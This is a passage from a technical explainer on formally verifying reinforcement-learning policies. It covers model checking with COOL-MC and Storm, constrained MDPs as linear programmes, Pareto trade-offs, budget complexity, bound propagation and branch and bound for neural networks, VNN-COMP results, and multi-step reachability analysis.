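| Freeway: gets across the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 0.07 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
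| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

The most important row is Crazy Climber, where the policy never collides according to the shortcut, but the policy that actually runs is certain to collide eventually. The property has no step bound, so even a small chance of a collision can become a certainty if it keeps recurring. A step limit would probably have given a less extreme result, but the shortcut would still have missed every collision caused by a less likely action.

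The number of layers and neurons doesn't limit the method, since it doesn't use the network's internal structure. (The Crazy Climber network has two layers of 1,024 neurons.) Nearly all the time goes into building the chain, and Gross and Spieker describe the model checking time as negligible. Building only the reachable part didn't reduce the number of states here either. In all four rows, the actual policy reaches as many states as the whole model contains, presumably because a PPO policy gives nearly every action some probability. There were, however, 28% to 42% fewer transitions.

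The policy also has to choose each action based only on the current state. If its choices depend on the time step or on a running total, the state has to include that information.

Gross's later paper checks networks whose weights a language model wrote directly, without training. The verification step is the same, and two of the paper's results also apply to trained networks. In one run of the taxi task, a network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states considered but satisfied the fuel requirement with probability 0. In another task, networks that were right in only 39% of states still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their errors didn't affect the outcome. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy meets a requirement over a whole episode.

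Gross also took six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three. All six had completed both jobs with probability 1 in the two-job model. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job result could not have shown this difference, because episodes in that model end after the second job.

Researchers have also applied COOL-MC, the tool used in these experiments, to more practical problems. *COOL-MC* (2026) covers policies for maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) covers policies for treating intensive-care patients. In the sepsis study, researchers also removed the policy's input features one at a time and recomputed the probability of survival to see which feature mattered most. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language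 Models* (2025) applies model checking to language models that choose actions from the current state alone.

### Finding the best feasible policy

To find out whether any policy meets the limits, the designer can stop thinking about policies and work with the probabilities they produce. Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. These numbers together are the policy's *occupation measure*. Every expected total is a weighted sum of them, so the constrained problem becomes a *linear programme*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

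maximise Σ_t Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to

- Σ_a μ_0(s, a) = ρ(s) for every state s
- Σ_a μ_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ and every t from 0 to H − 2
- Σ_t Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, a) · C_i(s, a) ≤ d_i for every cost i
- μ_t(s, a) ≥ 0 for every t, s and a

The first two lines are a kind of bookkeeping. The probability of being in a state has to equal the probability that flowed into it. A solution gives a policy by division:

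π_t(a | s) = μ_t(s, a) / Σ_b μ_t(s, b)

In states that the policy never reaches at step t, the denominator is zero and the policy can take any action. The programme also covers policies with memory, because their occupation measures satisfy the same equations. The division then produces a memoryless policy with the same expected reward and costs.

The robot has five states in which it still has to choose a route, and two routes in each, so its programme has ten variables. One optimal solution is:

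| Step and state | μ for the short route | μ for the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0, state (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, state (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1, state (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2, state (2, 0) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2, state (2, 1) | 0 | 0.1 |

The short-route and long-route columns each add up to x = 1.5. The expected totals are a reward of 10 · 1.5 + 6 · 1.5 = 24, 0.15 intrusions and 1.5 units of battery. Under this policy, the robot tosses a coin to choose its route for the first trip, takes the short route on the second and the long one on the third.

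If no policy meets the limits, the programme has no solution, and there is a short proof of this. Suppose the intrusion limit were 0.09. Every policy has J_C1 = 0.1x and J_C2 = 3 − x, so 10 · J_C1 + J_C2 is always 3. Meeting both limits would require this sum to be at most 10 · 0.09 + 2 = 2.9, so no policy can meet both. Anyone can check this proof without solving the programme.

### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

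If the robot has to fix all three routes in advance, its best plan is to go short once and long twice, for a reward of 22. Going short twice would cause 0.2 intrusions on average, which is over the limit. A deterministic policy that reacts to events can do slightly better. The robot goes short on the first trip and afterwards goes short only if it disturbed somebody on the previous trip. This gives x = 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 and a reward of 22.44, the most that any deterministic policy on the robot's states can earn within the limits. In effect, this policy uses the intrusions as a source of randomness. Letting the robot choose routes at random raises the reward to 24.

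Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, use a small example to prove that randomising can be necessary even to meet the limits. An agent chooses once between two roads. One road satisfies only the first of two requirements, and the other satisfies only the second. If each requirement must hold with probability at least one half, the agent must choose each road with probability exactly one half.

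If a CMDP with m cost limits has an optimal policy, it has one that chooses at random in at most m combinations of state and step and is deterministic in all the others. This follows from a general fact about linear programmes. If there is an optimal solution, there is one at a corner of the set of allowed solutions, and a corner has no more positive variables than the number of equations plus the number of limits it meets exactly. Here there is one equation for each state at each step. Every state the policy reaches needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there, and a random choice needs more than one. That leaves at most one extra positive variable for each limit met exactly, and so at most m in total.

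For the robot, only the intrusion limit is binding, and the table above has six positive variables for five states. Policy A earns the same reward but chooses randomly in two states, (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it isn't a corner. In a model with 10,000 states and three limits, choosing randomly in three states would be enough. This bound holds for the best policy under limits on expected totals, but not necessarily for the policies that training finds.

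### The price of an intrusion

Raising the intrusion limit from 0.15 to 0.16 would let x rise from 1.5 to 1.6 and the reward from 24 to 24.4. This is a rate of 40 units of reward per additional intrusion allowed, which is the limit's Lagrange multiplier. The battery limit's multiplier is zero because the best policies use only 1.5 of the two units allowed, so raising that limit would not increase the reward.

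Multipliers can also prove that a policy is the best. For any prices λ_i ≥ 0, define

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ_i λ_i · (J_Ci(π) − d_i)

For a feasible policy, each bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the reward. The highest value of L over all policies, feasible or not, is therefore an upper bound on what any feasible policy can earn. With a price λ on intrusions and none on battery use, the robot has

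L = 18 + 4x − λ · (0.1x − 0.15)

The highest value is 30 at λ = 0, 27 at λ = 20, 24 at λ = 40, and 27 at λ = 60. The lowest of these bounds, 24, equals policy A's reward, so no feasible policy can earn more.

The penalty doesn't determine the robot's policy, however, because every policy gets the same blended score at a penalty of 40. A short route is worth 10 − 40 · 0.1 = 6, the same as a long one. Such ties arise whenever the best feasible policy has to randomise, since an optimal policy randomises only between actions that are equally good at the right penalties. To get a feasible policy, the designer has to go back to the occupation measure. Training methods that use multipliers usually also have to find the penalty by trial and error, because the model is unknown.

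### Trade-offs between several objectives

Researchers in verification have studied the same problem in terms of temporal-logic properties. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) ask whether one policy can satisfy several such properties, each with its own required probability. They reduce this to a linear programme over expected numbers of visits, which play the role of the occupation measure in processes without a fixed end. The method takes time polynomial in the size of the model. The resulting policies may need memory as well as randomness, but randomness alone is enough if each property only requires reaching a certain set of states.

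Their first example has a single decision with three options. Option 1 reaches target P_1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches P_2. Option 2 reaches P_2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches P_1. Option 3 reaches both with probability 0.5. The *Pareto curve* consists of the achievable pairs of probabilities in which raising one requires lowering the other. Here it runs from (0, 0.8) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0). If the policy must reach P_1 with probability at least 0.55, the best policy tosses a fair coin between options 1 and 3 and reaches P_2 with probability 0.25. Without randomising, only option 1 meets the requirement, and it never reaches P_2.

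Etessami and colleagues show that the number of corners on a Pareto curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with only two targets. They therefore show how to approximate the curve to within any chosen relative error.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, study queries that maximise one quantity while bounding the others, as a CMDP does. These quantities can be expected totals over a fixed number of steps. They argue that linear programming is impractical for such totals because it needs a separate set of variables for every step. With 10,000 states, four actions and 1,000 steps, the programme above would have 40 million variables.

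Forejt and colleagues' method instead solves a series of ordinary problems, each with a single blended reward. On the three-option example, it could start by putting all the weight on P_1, which selects option 1, and then all the weight on P_2, which selects option 2. The next weights, 4/7 and 3/7, are chosen so that options 1 and 2 score the same. Option 3 scores higher than both with these weights, so it is a new corner. Repeating the step for options 1 and 3, and then for options 2 and 3, finds nothing better, which proves that the curve is complete. Each blended problem needs only value iteration, the repeated backward step described above. Forejt and colleagues report that the method ran up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times larger.

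Fixed weights can thus give the corners of the curve, but a cost limit usually falls between two corners, where the best policy is a mixture. For the robot, the corners are "always short" and "always long". Tossing a coin once at the start of each episode to choose between them gives policy C, which strands the robot in half of its episodes.

### Why a budget is harder than an average

Policy C would violate a limit on the probability of using more than two battery units. Such a limit is easy to check for the robot, but in general these limits are much harder to check than limits on expected cost.

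Suppose a robot makes 50 trips and tosses a fair coin before each one to choose between a short route, which uses no battery, and a long route, which uses c_i units on trip i. The c_i are all different. The expected total is half their sum, but the probability of staying within a budget B depends on how many of the 2^50 possible sets of long trips (over a thousand trillion) have a total of at most B. A program can avoid listing these sets by storing, after each trip, one probability for each running total up to B. This works well if B is 100. If the c_i are ten-digit numbers, B may be in the billions, and the program may have to store billions of probabilities, even though B takes only a few more digits to write down.

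Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, determine how hard the problem is when the budget and the costs are written as ordinary numbers. They ask whether the total cost stays within the budget with at least a given probability:

| Model | Complexity of the budget question |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no cycles | PP-complete |
| Fixed policy, cycles allowed | in PSPACE |
| Free choice of policy, no cycles | PSPACE-complete |
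| Free choice of policy, cycles allowed | EXP-complete |

PP contains NP, PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP contains those solvable in exponential time. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, and the hardest problems in PP and PSPACE are very unlikely to have one. A finite-horizon CMDP has no cycles if each state gets a separate copy for each step, so the first and third rows apply to it. Checking even one fixed policy is therefore hard in the worst case, although computing its expected cost takes only one pass of backward recursion.

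These results concern large numbers, but many real costs are small. If the budget is a few hundred intrusions or battery units, keeping a running total is practical. Haase and Kiefer also consider how large a budget must be to suffice with a given probability, which a program can find by binary search over budgets. For policy B, two battery units suffice with probability 0.875, so a designer needs two units for a probability of 0.85 and three for 0.95.

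Checking several cost limits at once is harder still. For non-negative costs that add up until the agent reaches a target, Randour and colleagues give a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the query, which includes the number of limits. They argue that this is acceptable because queries are usually short and models large. If costs can also be negative, the problem with several costs is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. This is another reason to keep costs non-negative, although a fixed horizon avoids the difficulty by leaving only finitely many histories to consider.

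### Cost bounds in Storm

Storm has a query for the probability of reaching a goal before an accumulated cost exceeds a bound. In the board game, `Pmax=? [ F{"rounds"}<=20 "PlayersWon" ]` gives the highest probability of winning within 20 rounds. Volk and colleagues ran this query for every bound from 0 to 40 and plotted the results. The best policy for such a query may depend on how many rounds have passed, so Storm represents the policy with a small amount of memory.

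The traditional way to answer these queries is to add the running total to the state, which can multiply the number of states by the size of the bound. Hahn and Hartmanns avoid this by using the fact that the total never falls. They compute the probabilities for a remaining budget of 0, then use those to compute the probabilities for 1, and so on, reusing the original states at every level. This also gives the probability for every smaller budget, and so the whole distribution of the cost up to the bound, not just its mean.

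Two bounds can apply to the same episode. For example, the warehouse may want the robot to finish with at most one intrusion and at most two units of battery used. If the modeller adds both running totals to the state, this becomes an ordinary reachability property that Storm can check. Policy A satisfies it with probability 0.995, policy B with 0.868 and policy C with 0.486. Tracking both totals multiplies the number of states, since budgets of 100 and 50 give 101 · 51 = 5,151 combinations of totals for each original state.

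With a multi-objective query, Storm instead searches for one policy that meets several separate conditions, which needn't all hold in the same episode. For example, Volk and colleagues ask for the maximum expected game length among policies that win with probability at least 0.6.

### State explosion

Running totals are one case of a general problem known as *state explosion*. The number of states is roughly the product of the number of values each variable can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gross and Spieker's Avoidance model has 15,625 states, which is 25³, as expected for an agent and two obstacles on a grid of 25 squares. A third obstacle would bring it to 390,625 and a fourth to nearly ten million. If the network took as long per state as it did in their experiment, about 0.08 seconds, building the chain would take more than nine hours with three obstacles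 and over nine days with four.

A model checker can avoid part of the growth by storing the transitions as a decision diagram, a compressed graph in which repeated patterns appear only once. In the board game, 946 nodes represent 44,954 transitions. The model checker can also merge states that behave identically, which reduces the number of states in that game by 95%.

This second technique may not work when the policy is a neural network. Two states that are equivalent in the warehouse, such as mirror images of each other, can be merged only if the policy also treats them alike, and a trained network may not. Merging equivalent states also doesn't help if a variable is continuous, such as a robot's exact position or a laser reading. The model then has infinitely many states, and a verifier has to group them into regions and analyze what the network does throughout each one.

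## How is a neural-network policy checked over continuous states?

When a policy's inputs are continuous, a verifier has to check whole regions of them at once. Marzari and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into *step-wise verification*, which checks single decisions of the network and ignores what happens next, and *multi-step verification*, which checks the network and its environment together over many steps.

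### Checking a single decision

A step-wise problem consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The verifier checks whether f maps any input in X to an output in Y. For the robot with an obstacle dead ahead, X contains the sensor readings close to that situation, and Y contains the outputs in which "forward" has the highest number.

One approach is to look for a counterexample. An exact solver turns the network, X and Y into a set of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies all of them. If it proves that none exists, the policy is safe on X. Searches that need less computation, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, run the network on promising inputs and can disprove a property but not prove it.

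The other approach is *bound propagation*. The verifier starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. The resulting set contains every output the network can produce on X, and usually some that it can't, so it is an *over-approximation* of the reachable set.

There are three possible outcomes:

- Proved: the over-approximated set contains no unsafe output.
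- Refuted: the verifier has a specific input in X whose output is in Y.
- Undecided: the set overlaps Y, but the verifier has no counterexample. The overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network never produces.

Marzari and colleagues define the bound-propagation version differently, with a policy violating the property exactly when the whole reachable set lies inside Y. Such a policy does violate it, because every input in X leads to an unsafe output. But a policy that goes wrong on one input in a million also violates the property, even though nearly all of its outputs are outside Y. Proving safety requires the over-approximated set to lie entirely outside Y.

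### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has a single input x between 0.2 and 0.4 and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x − 0.3)

h2 = ReLU(0.3 − x)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot takes the unsafe action if h1 + h2 − 0.15 is positive.

Since x − 0.3 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, h1 lies between 0 and 0.1, and so does h2. The output is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.05 and at least −0.15. This range includes positive numbers, so the bounds don't establish whether the output can be positive. They allow both neurons to be 0.1 at once, which is impossible because x would have to be both 0.4 and 0.2.

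Splitting the region at 0.3 removes the problem. For x from 0.2 to 0.3, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.1, so the output is at most −0.05. For x from 0.3 to 0.4, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 0.1, so the bound is again −0.05. This proves that the network never takes the unsafe action anywhere in the region.

A better kind of bound makes the split unnecessary. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

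ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

because the right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Here it gives h1 ≤ 0.5 · (x − 0.2) and h2 ≤ 0.5 · (0.4 − x). In the sum, x cancels, so h1 + h2 is at most 0.1 and the output at most −0.05. These *linear bounds* keep track of how each neuron depends on the input, whereas intervals discard that information. Marzari and colleagues find that bound-propagation methods consistently outperform exact solvers on reinforcement-learning policies as the number of properties grows. They single out two tools that use tight linear bounds, α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl.

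### Branch and bound

Most networks need both better bounds and splitting. *Branch and bound* combines them in a loop:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the current region.
2. If they exclude every unsafe output, set the region aside as proved. If an input in the region turns out to be unsafe, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise split the region and repeat the procedure on each part.

The verifier can split the range of an input, as in the example, or it can split on a neuron by treating the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. Once it has fixed the case for every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can settle the question exactly. Splitting on neurons is therefore complete for ReLU networks. Splitting only the inputs may never finish if the output reaches the edge of Y without entering it.

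The number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of them, but the problem is NP-hard.

The reason is that a small network can represent a logic puzzle. In the *satisfiability problem*, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every one of a list of clauses holds. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "a or not b or c", the neuron

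ReLU(b − a − c)

is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) enforces this, since it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Adding up all these terms gives an output that reaches zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches zero could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

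*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on the same idea. It turns 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. The right answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers.

### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample doesn't show how much of the region is unsafe. *Enumeration* looks for the whole set:

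Γ = { x in X : f(x) is in Y }

If the number 0.15 in the two-neuron network were 0.09, the robot would take the unsafe action whenever x is more than 0.09 away from 0.3. Γ would then consist of the inputs from 0.2 up to 0.21 and those above 0.39, which make up 10% of the region. Marchesini and colleagues used this percentage, called the violation, as a penalty in training. A designer can also use Γ to decide where to collect more training data or switch to a safer controller.

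Exact enumeration is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a satisfiability problem. Counting is generally harder than finding out whether there is one. Approximate methods find only part of the set or rely on sampling. Marzari and colleagues reproduce the following comparison, in which coverage is the share of the unsafe set that a method found:

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
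|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
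| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, covering 90% of the unsafe set instead of all of it made the computation about 500 times faster with PREMAP and more than 20,000 times faster with RF-ProVe. The two ProVe methods use sampling and accept a small error, presumably by reporting some safe inputs as unsafe. Marzari helped develop both ProVe methods, and the figures come from one of his own papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

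None of the approximate results would prove a policy safe, since each method missed between 9% and 25% of the unsafe inputs. A proof requires an approximation that contains every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones. If such a set is empty, the policy is safe on X.

### How well current verifiers perform

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for step-wise verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. The 2026 competition had 13 tools from eleven teams, while Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams the year before. These are the results of the five highest-ranked tools in the main track:

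| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

The last column includes refutations without a valid counterexample, so not all of these errors are false proofs. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means a language model wrote most of the program. It still came a close second and had no incorrect results.

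A bug can make a verifier unsound even when its underlying method is sound. When two tools disagreed, the organisers sided with the one that reported a violation only if it produced a valid counterexample. This rule doesn't catch the error if every tool misses the same counterexample, so one benchmark hides counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues also want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

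Rounding also causes errors here, as in model checking, because most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers but computers run networks with rounded ones. In 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples whose outputs missed the threshold by up to 0.0001, but didn't count them as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

Many of the benchmarks concern image classifiers, so the ranking is only a rough guide to performance on policies. The best-known control benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The earliest verification attempts took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. The benchmark's time limit is now 116 seconds.

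Larger networks remain difficult to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of the verifier α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. Given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, it ran out of time on 2,994.

### Following the policy over many steps

A step-wise proof can show that a robot doesn't drive forward when an obstacle is close, but the robot may still turn left into a wall. To rule this out, the verifier needs a model of the dynamics. Let F(s, u) be the state that follows state s and control u, and let R_0 be the set of starting states. The verifier then alternates between the network and the dynamics for t = 0, …, H − 1:

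- U_t contains every control f(s) for s in R_t.
- R_{t+1} contains every next state F(s, u) for s in R_t and u in U_t.

If none of the sets R_0 to R_H contains an unsafe state, no episode can reach one. If a random disturbance has known limits, the verifier includes every value within them.

Each set contains some states that can't occur, and the next round starts from all of them. Suppose a robot's position x starts between −1 and 1, and the network moves it halfway back to the centre at every step:

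u = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x) = −0.5x

x′ = x + u

The true position halves each time. With intervals, the verifier knows only that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5. Its bound on the distance from the centre grows by half at every step. Linear bounds retain most of the connection between x and u. If x lies between −r and r, they place u within 0.25r of −0.5x, and the bound shrinks by a quarter per step. The greatest distance from the centre is then:

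| Step | True value | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.237 | 7.59 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 57.7 |

If positions more than 2 from the centre are unsafe, the interval method fails at the second step, although the robot never gets near those positions.

The same thing happens in realistic problems. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 control tasks with known dynamics. In one task, a network trained by reinforcement learning has to dock a spacecraft. For 40 seconds, with one decision per second, the spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations looked stable, but the reachable set computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove safety only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki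 and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, and no tool has solved the full task.

Splitting the starting set reduces the error but takes time. The tool CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces to verify a quadrotor's controller for 50 steps, and took almost an hour. CORA verified the same controller in 33 seconds, so the choice of method can matter more than the amount of splitting.

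CROWN-Reach proved 14 of the 22 properties it reported on, refuted seven and left one undecided. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Most of them imitate an existing controller, so few are learned policies in the sense used here. Marzari and colleagues regard the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification of reinforcement learning as an open problem, which these 12 tasks only partly solve.

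The results also depend on details of the model. One task is to balance a pendulum with a network that updates its control every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum reaches a target range in time and stays there. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and found a trajectory that arrives too late. In an aircraft task, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with different accelerations. For one starting climb rate, the aircraft avoids a near-collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the one that leads towards the other aircraft.

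### Proving that the policy never leaves a safe region

A designer can avoid accumulating errors over many steps by finding a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, then proving that no single step under the policy leads out of it. The system then stays in the set, and therefore safe, for any number of steps. In the example with the shrinking position, the set from −1 to 1 has this property. Linear bounds prove it because they place the next position between −0.75 and 0.75. Interval bounds can't prove it because they allow a next position of 1.5.

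For more complex systems, a second neural network can learn to describe such a set. The *cersyve* benchmark in VNN-COMP contains 18 of these networks for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network includes the policy and the dynamics, so an ordinary step-wise verifier can check it. But the check has to cover the entire bounded state space rather than a small region around one input, and it depends on known dynamics. If the check fails, the policy may still be safe, because a different set might work.

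### How MOSAIC bounds a probability

Reachable sets show what can happen but not how often. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a method that turns a continuous system into a finite one and then applies probabilistic model checking. It assumes known, deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy. The randomness comes from faults in executing actions. In the experiments, each action had a 20% probability of being executed twice.

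MOSAIC covers the starting states with boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable. The network may take different actions within a box, so MOSAIC uses branch and bound to divide the box into pieces that each have a single action. Interval arithmetic then gives the next box for each piece and each possible fault. The boxes become the states of a finite model. The system could be in any piece of a box, so the model checker always uses the piece that makes failure most likely, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

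For example, suppose a cart moves forward by 0.1 if its position is below 0.8 and back by 0.1 otherwise, and fails at 0.95 or beyond. Consider a box that runs from 0.7 to 0.9:

| Piece | Executed once (80%) | Executed twice (20%) | Bound on failure in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 up to 0.8 (forward) | 0.8 up to 0.9 | 0.9 up to 1.0, overlaps failure | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 (back) | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 |

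The bound for the whole box is 0.2, the larger of the two, which is too high for some positions. A cart at 0.72 reaches only 0.92 even if the action is executed twice. Splitting the first piece at 0.75 would lower the bound for positions below that point to 0. MOSAIC refines its boxes this way wherever the bound is too high.

Bacci and Parker prove that, for every starting state in a box and any fixed number of steps, the highest failure probability in the finite model is at least as high as the true failure probability. They tested MOSAIC on networks with three layers of 64 neurons that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. For the pendulum, the finite model had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 refinements, and the computation took roughly 50 minutes. The cart needed up to 75,000 states and half an hour. In both tasks, parts of the starting region had a failure bound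 at or close to zero.

These results covered only seven steps, although training episodes could last 1,000. MOSAIC was an early prototype. The closed-loop tools of 2026 handle dozens of steps but don't calculate probabilities.

A finite model doesn't provide such a bound if it leaves out possible transitions. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, build a graph from recorded episodes by grouping similar states, and check it with Storm. They acknowledge that a policy may be unsafe even if the graph contains no violation, so they then use simulation to search risky and rarely visited states. They treat any violation in the graph as proof that the policy is unsafe, which seems too strong, because a path in the graph can join parts of different episodes into a sequence that no single episode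 could follow. A violation found in the graph should therefore be replayed in the real system or a simulator.

### Which cost limits these methods can prove

The methods prove different claims about a CMDP. Here C is the total cost of an episode and d is its limit:

| What the verifier proves | What follows for the cost limit |
|---|---|
| The network never takes a forbidden action anywhere in X | If the cost counts only that action in X, C = 0 in every episode |
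| No state with a positive cost is reachable within H steps | C = 0 in every episode |
| The running total can't exceed c within H steps | C ≤ c in every episode, so the limit holds if c ≤ d |
| The probability of failure is at most p from every starting state | A cost charged once per failed episode averages at most p, so the limit holds if p ≤ d |

The first claim doesn't depend on the dynamics, because the cost applies to the decision, not its consequences. But X has to include every input for which the action is forbidden. A proof about one small region around an obstacle leaves all other obstacles unchecked.

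For the third claim, we add the running total to the state, as in a finite model, and the verifier computes how large it can become. This bounds the total in the worst episode, which may be far above the average, so it can't always prove that a policy meets a limit on expected cost. For policy A of the delivery robot, the bound proves that the battery limit is met, but the worst case for intrusions is two, which doesn't prove that the average is at most 0.15.

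Probabilities are also necessary if the policy chooses at random. Many networks turn their output numbers into probabilities that are never exactly zero, so the claim that such a network never goes forward is false. A verifier can still bound the probability. With the usual formula, an action whose number is at least g below the highest has a probability of at most

1 / (1 + e^g)

With g = 5 this is about 0.0067. If a verifier proves this gap for every input where the action is forbidden, an episode of 1,000 steps contains at most 6.7 forbidden actions on average. The policy would then meet a limit of 25, even though a forbidden action remains possible at every step.

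A counterexample doesn't necessarily show that a policy violates its cost limit. A verifier that checks one step at a time may find an unsafe decision at an input that never arises when the policy runs. If the limit is on average cost, a single high-cost trajectory doesn't show a violation either. In a continuous model, a single starting state usually has probability zero, so the trajectory doesn't affect the average unless trajectories that start nearby also have high costs.

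### Policies with memory

Most of these methods assume that the network's action depends only on its current input. The action of a *recurrent network* also depends on a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses as memory. For an observation o, the verifier has to determine whether the action f(h, o) is unsafe for any hidden state h that a real history could produce.

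Those hidden states are difficult to describe. Suppose a recurrent network follows policy C and remembers its coin toss as 0 or 1. An interval from 0 to 1 contains both values but also 0.5, which no history produces. If the network would act unsafely at 0.5, a verifier that uses this interval can't prove that the policy is safe.

If the dynamics are known and the horizon is fixed at H steps, the verifier can add the network's hidden state to the environment's state and track both over those steps. But a hidden state may contain dozens of numbers, and Marzari and colleagues warn that the abstract model can grow exponentially with either the size of the hidden state or the horizon. Others have replaced the hidden state with a finite set of values, which makes model checking possible but requires a further approximation. The common shortcut is to check the network for a fixed number of steps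 with slightly disturbed inputs, which tests robustness to noise but leaves out uncertainty about the hidden state.

A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, takes in a stretch of the history directly. A mechanism called attention weights each part, using exponentials and multiplying computed values together. The network therefore isn't linear even with every ReLU fixed, so the argument that branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks doesn't apply. α,β-CROWN can compute sound bounds for transformers, but Marzari and colleagues don't consider this ready for reinforcement-learning policies.

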